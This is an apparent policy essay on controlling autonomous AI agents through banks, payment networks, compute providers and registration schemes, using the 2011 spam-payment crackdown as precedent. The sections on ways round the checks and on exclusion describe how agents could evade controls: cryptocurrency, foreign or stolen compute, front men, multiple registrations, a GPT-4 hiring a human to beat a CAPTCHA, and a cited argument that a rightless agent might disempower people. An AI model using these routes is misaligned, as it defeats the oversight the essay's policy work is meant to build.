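Payment has the strictest checks. American banks must reasonably believe they know who each customer is. According to the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, a shop usually needs a bank-approved payment processor to accept cards. The card networks require banks and processors to have policies that protect customers.

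Setting up a company is much easier. To form a limited liability company in Delaware, the founder has to give an address and identify someone who can receive legal papers, but does not have to say who owns the company.

Programs usually deal with a website or bank through an API, an interface that defines which requests the operator will accept. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that these interfaces can do much to keep agents from exceeding their authority. For example, a bank's interface can let an agent read a balance but not transfer money. Such limits work less well against an agent that has stolen someone else's login.

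People can help an agent get past most of these checks. In 2023 GPT-4 hired a person through the website Taskrabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Denton describes the case in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog.

A capable agent would also have uses for the courts. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that buys market data and sues for a refund when the seller fails to deliver. An agent without a legal identity could pay for the data, but, like a drug dealer, it could not sue if the seller cheated.

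### When banks dropped the spammers' shops

Email spam is the best precedent for using suppliers in this way. Around 2010, much spam advertised medicines, counterfeit software and fake luxury goods. The spammers worked on commission, typically 40% of each sale for medicines. The businesses that paid them, called affiliate programs, ran the online shops and took customers' card payments.

For a study published in 2011, researchers bought goods from these shops to find out which banks received the money. Three banks handled payments for the shops behind more than 95% of the spam. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, explains that this mattered because a shop could replace a lost web address within minutes for a few dollars, but might need weeks to replace a lost bank.

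It could also lose the money its bank held in reserve. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, in case customers demanded refunds. A program that took in $1 million a month could have $600,000 held back at any time, and it might lose all of it if the bank closed its account for illegal sales.

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods, which let companies whose brands were being copied act quickly. An investigator would buy a fake product, and the card network would use the payment to identify the shop's bank, which it could fine. That November a large software company began complaining about every program that sold counterfeit copies of its products and pursued each new account they opened. Soon a member of a Russian-speaking forum wrote that all of these programs had closed.

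That was a slight exaggeration, since two programs kept their banks by switching from the company's products to other companies' software. But McCoy and colleagues concluded that the campaign had devastated the trade. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that brand owners might do more against such crime than stricter piracy laws would.

The results for pharmacies were weaker. McCoy and colleagues followed 233 merchant accounts, 48 of which had drawn complaints, and recorded what happened after each account fell out of use. Among accounts with complaints, the program's next sale went through a different bank 69% of the time, and 21% of the time the researchers could buy nothing more. Among accounts without complaints, the figures were 45% and 18%. Complaints therefore mostly forced programs to change banks. They seem to have stopped sales more often for software (six of 16 accounts led to no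 further purchase) than for pharmacies (four of 32). These numbers are small, and some programs may have resumed sales later.

Pharmacies also hid what they sold. In 2010 they labeled almost 90% of their card sales correctly, but by mid-2012 they were labeling up to 70% as something else, such as cosmetics or groceries. Some tried to screen out investigators by asking new customers for photo identification, but this drove away real customers too. One spammer said that only about 10% of his orders were going through. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) reports that by 2016, new intermediaries were selling card processing to counterfeit shops that banks would not serve.

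The precedent suggests that pressure on a few suppliers can close a trade if someone keeps it up against every seller. But an AI agent may depend less on card payments than the shops did. Their customers were used to paying by card, and programs that tried PayPal or Bitcoin instead did not succeed. An agent also buys things, so it can look for suppliers who accept whatever money it has. If it turns to crime, its victims may pay in cryptocurrency, as ransomware victims already do. Pressure on the card networks alone would therefore hurt an agent less than it hurt the counterfeiters.

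### Making suppliers refuse unregistered agents

*Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (Cowen and Pearson, August 2026) explores, but does not recommend, applying similar pressure to agents that nobody controls. An agent would register, put up money that a court could seize, and receive a digital key to identify itself. Companies that sold it compute or moved its money would have to check the key, and might be liable for harm done by any unregistered agent they served.

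The law would therefore not need to compel the agent directly. Cowen and Pearson borrow an analogy from Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who compares an unregistered agent to a ship without a nationality. The authorities may presume such a ship is unlawful, and law-abiding suppliers may refuse to serve it.

An agent has to put up money because it cannot be made to pay more than it owns. Suppose an agent can gain $5,000 by taking a dangerous shortcut that has a 20% chance of making it liable for $100,000 in damage. If it has $100,000, its expected loss is $20,000, so it should not take the shortcut. If it has only $10,000, its expected loss is $2,000, so the shortcut is profitable on average. The agent would need at least $25,000 for liability to deter it.

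Few agents may have that much, so Cowen and Pearson suggest insurance instead. An insurer would charge more to cover agents with a bad record, as car insurers do with drivers. This fails if an agent can drop its old identity and return with a clean record.

A court can seize a registered agent's money, but the model and code that made the decision may carry on under another registration. Cowen and Pearson also point out that an agent could register many times, so that each penalty reached only part of its wealth. They add that unless someone lends an agent its first deposit, it must already have earned and saved the money outside the system.

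They also concede that the rules would not catch an agent determined to avoid them. It could use private hardware, stolen keys or suppliers who ignored the law. The rules would mainly affect agents already inclined to obey.

The economist James Broughel replied that every regulation has this weakness. Criminals open bank accounts with false papers, but governments still require banks to check identities, because the checks improve behaviour overall. He agreed, though, that agents that don't need lawful suppliers would be mostly beyond the reach of such rules.

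Broughel also defended the use of chokepoints, which has a bad reputation in the United States. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which pressed banks to drop lawful businesses such as payday lenders and gun dealers. The department ended the operation in 2017 after admitting that it was hurting legitimate companies. Broughel thought the government had chosen the wrong targets, but that the method was legitimate if a public law directed it at conduct nobody defends.

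He proposed that compute and payment companies collect a small fee on each transaction an agent makes. At one cent per email, sending ten million spam messages would cost $100,000. But an agent that earned $5 from each transaction would lose only 0.2% of its income to a one-cent fee. The fee would therefore deter crimes that depend on huge numbers of attempts but hardly affect other crimes.

### Using the payment system

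Payment companies already have to look for money laundering and block people under sanctions, so they could check agents more easily than most suppliers could. Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments division but was giving his own views, argued that a few institutions handle so much of the world's money that they can watch transactions and stop them. Governments could make people register any wallet an agent controls, limit what the agent may buy or how much it may spend, and cut the agent off in an emergency. They could relax these rules if agents proved less dangerous than feared.

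Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an identification system that would work somewhat like car number plates. A supplier could confirm that an agent had a registered owner without learning the owner's name. The registry would reveal the name if the agent caused harm. A bank could demand more information for a large transfer than a shop would for a small purchase.

Hadfield and colleagues also warn that strict limits on payments could push agents towards cryptocurrency, where users don't have to identify themselves and victims cannot reverse payments. They suggest training agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person approves, which might help with ordinary agents but not with unconstrained ones.

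### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. It could own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. A public register would list its owners and digital keys, and a supplier could check a key in a fraction of a second.

The agent in charge could give other copies keys with limited permissions. One copy might be able to spend up to $100, while another could read documents but buy nothing. If a copy used a valid key to break the law, the whole company would be responsible, so the agent in charge would have good reason to be careful about which copies it trusted. The group would then have some of the internal discipline that managers give a lawful company.

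Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough agents and owners would choose to use A-corps. Someone hit by a driverless car never had the chance to check who ran it, and a money launderer would rather not know who his customers are. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to eventually require registration and to penalize businesses that fail to check for it.

An A-corp must have a human owner, so an untethered agent could not form one. Existing company law might already let it use another kind of company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, put a computer system in charge and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members. Cowen and Pearson note that other scholars dispute this. Lynn LoPucki argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software could operate through existing kinds of company and that the ease of forming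 them makes accountability harder.

Even if Bayern is right, such a company would still need a bank account, and the bank might reasonably ask who controlled it. Courts could take the assets of a company with no people behind it, but they would have no owner to punish.

Hadfield and colleagues report that lawmakers in Delaware introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July 2026. President Javier Milei of Argentina has proposed companies that AI agents would run. Hadfield and colleagues describe these companies as having human owners, while Cowen and Pearson write that agents could own them. The difference matters because a human owner gives the authorities someone to pursue. Several American states have meanwhile considered bills that would bar AI from legal personhood.

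### Ways round the checks

Cryptocurrency lets an agent hold money without a bank, but the agent still has to spend it. Denton thought most hiring and buying was still tied to ordinary finance, so the services that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money would remain useful checkpoints. Companies that issue cryptocurrencies can also help, as Tether did when American authorities seized funds from the guarantee market Xinbi. Cowen and Pearson imagine agents creating their own currency, but it would be worth little unless someone selling hardware or electricity accepted it.

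The compute market is probably harder to control. If a few large cloud companies checked every customer, an agent might rent from a small provider in another country or from people with spare machines. These sellers may offer less capacity or charge more, but an agent that can split its work among many machines needs less from each. It could also buy machines and run a model that anyone can download, or steal compute, as criminals do when they hijack other people's AI systems.

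A front company or a hired person can pass checks that an agent would fail, but using either brings back problems that the agent avoids by working with copies of itself. A frontman can inform on the agent or steal from it. Suppose he holds $50,000 of the agent's money and earns $2,000 a month. By the usual condition for repeated dealing, he gains by keeping the money unless he expects the job to last at least 25 months. The agent cannot sue him, and it would have to pay someone else to threaten him.

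Agents backed by a government, as North Korea's hackers are, would have less need for these methods at home, but they would still face checks when they bought from abroad.

### What exclusion would cost an agent

Suppose an agent runs 20 copies around the clock. At $1 an hour for each copy, the low price that Qu and colleagues cite, a lawful agent would pay $175,200 a year. An excluded agent may have to pay more to a seller willing to take the risk, and it may lose part of its income in laundering before it can spend it. The income it needs is

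lawful cost × (1 + extra price) ÷ (1 − share lost in laundering).

| Extra price for compute | Share lost in laundering | Income needed | Compared with a lawful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $175,200 | 1.0 times |
| None | 2% | about $179,000 | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 2% | about $268,000 | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 10% | $292,000 | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 30% | about $375,000 | 2.1 times |

Nobody has measured how much extra such an agent would pay for compute. The 30% figure for laundering is high, since some networks that serve drug traffickers charge 2% or less. If an agent could launder money at that rate and buy compute at the normal price, exclusion would cost it almost nothing. The policy's effect therefore depends on whether compute sellers take part as well as banks.

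The highest cost in the table would affect some agents much more than others. The blogging agent that Qu and colleagues describe earned about $200 in a week, enough to cover $168 of compute. In the worst case it would need $360 and could not keep going. A ransomware agent could easily pay. Suppose each break-in uses $168 of compute and one victim in 20 pays $100,000. The agent spends $3,360 on compute for each ransom, and in the worst case it would need $7,200 to cover that. Even after losing 30% of anything else it had to launder, it would make a large profit.

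Exclusion would therefore work best against agents doing low-paid work, and most of those agents may be honest. It could still slow the growth of profitable criminal agents. Suppose each copy earns $504 a week, and the group starts another copy whenever it has saved enough to run one for two weeks. At the lawful price, the group can double in size every week. If each copy costs $360 a week to run, doubling takes five weeks. After 20 weeks, one copy would have become 16. At the lawful price, it would have become more than a million if the group could find enough work.

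### Exclusion or admission?

The case for excluding agents from the lawful economy is that it makes lawbreaking more expensive, gives the authorities more chances to notice it, and denies agents the services that help lawful businesses grow. An agent that can own property, borrow and enforce contracts may become as large as a lawful company and then hide a crime inside honest work, as Volkswagen's engineers did. Cowen and Pearson worry that the agents most eager for money would collect the most of it, and that honest ones might have to copy their methods to compete.

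Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein made a safety case for admitting agents to the lawful economy in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which Cowen and Pearson summarize. They argued that an agent with its own goals would be extremely dangerous if it had no rights, because it would have no lawful way to pursue those goals and would know that anyone who caught it breaking the law had a reason to shut it down. Its best strategy might then be to disempower or destroy people first. Dean Ball used similar reasoning when he warned that a ban would push agents into crime, though he was concerned with how they would earn a living.

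Suppose a registered agent expects its lawful future to be worth $200,000. A fraud would bring in $30,000, with a 20% chance that the agent loses its registration and, with it, the $200,000. The expected loss is $40,000, so the agent does better by staying honest. An excluded agent has no registration to lose, so it would commit the fraud.

This argument depends on lawful work being profitable. Ball expects competition to leave many agents with barely enough to cover their costs, and such an agent would lose little if it were expelled. A deposit could replace the missing profits as a reason to behave. In this example, the deposit would have to be at least $150,000, which an agent making almost no profit could hardly afford without a backer.

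Admitting agents to the lawful economy also does nothing to stop one whose goal is harmful. Cowen and Pearson think money would have little effect on such an agent. Hadfield and colleagues doubt that agents need legal personhood at all, since existing law can often hold their owners responsible. They also worry that people would use an agent's legal identity to escape blame for what they told it to do.

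Whether exclusion reduces crime depends partly on how many agents can survive without lawful suppliers. Suppose 100 agents could support themselves if suppliers served them, and ten of these would commit crimes. If suppliers refuse all 100 and 30 survive through crime, exclusion triples the number of criminals. If only five survive, exclusion halves the number, but those five would probably be the best at avoiding detection. Cowen and Pearson make a similar point about shutting agents down, which they compare to antibiotics that leave the most resistant bacteria alive.

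I think the best policy would combine the two approaches by letting agents with an accountable owner buy freely and requiring suppliers to refuse all others. Most honest agents have a person or company behind them, so they would lose little. An agent without such an owner that wanted to obey the law would still need a lawful way to buy, perhaps by finding an owner willing to answer for it. Otherwise, it would face the danger that Salib and Goldstein describe.
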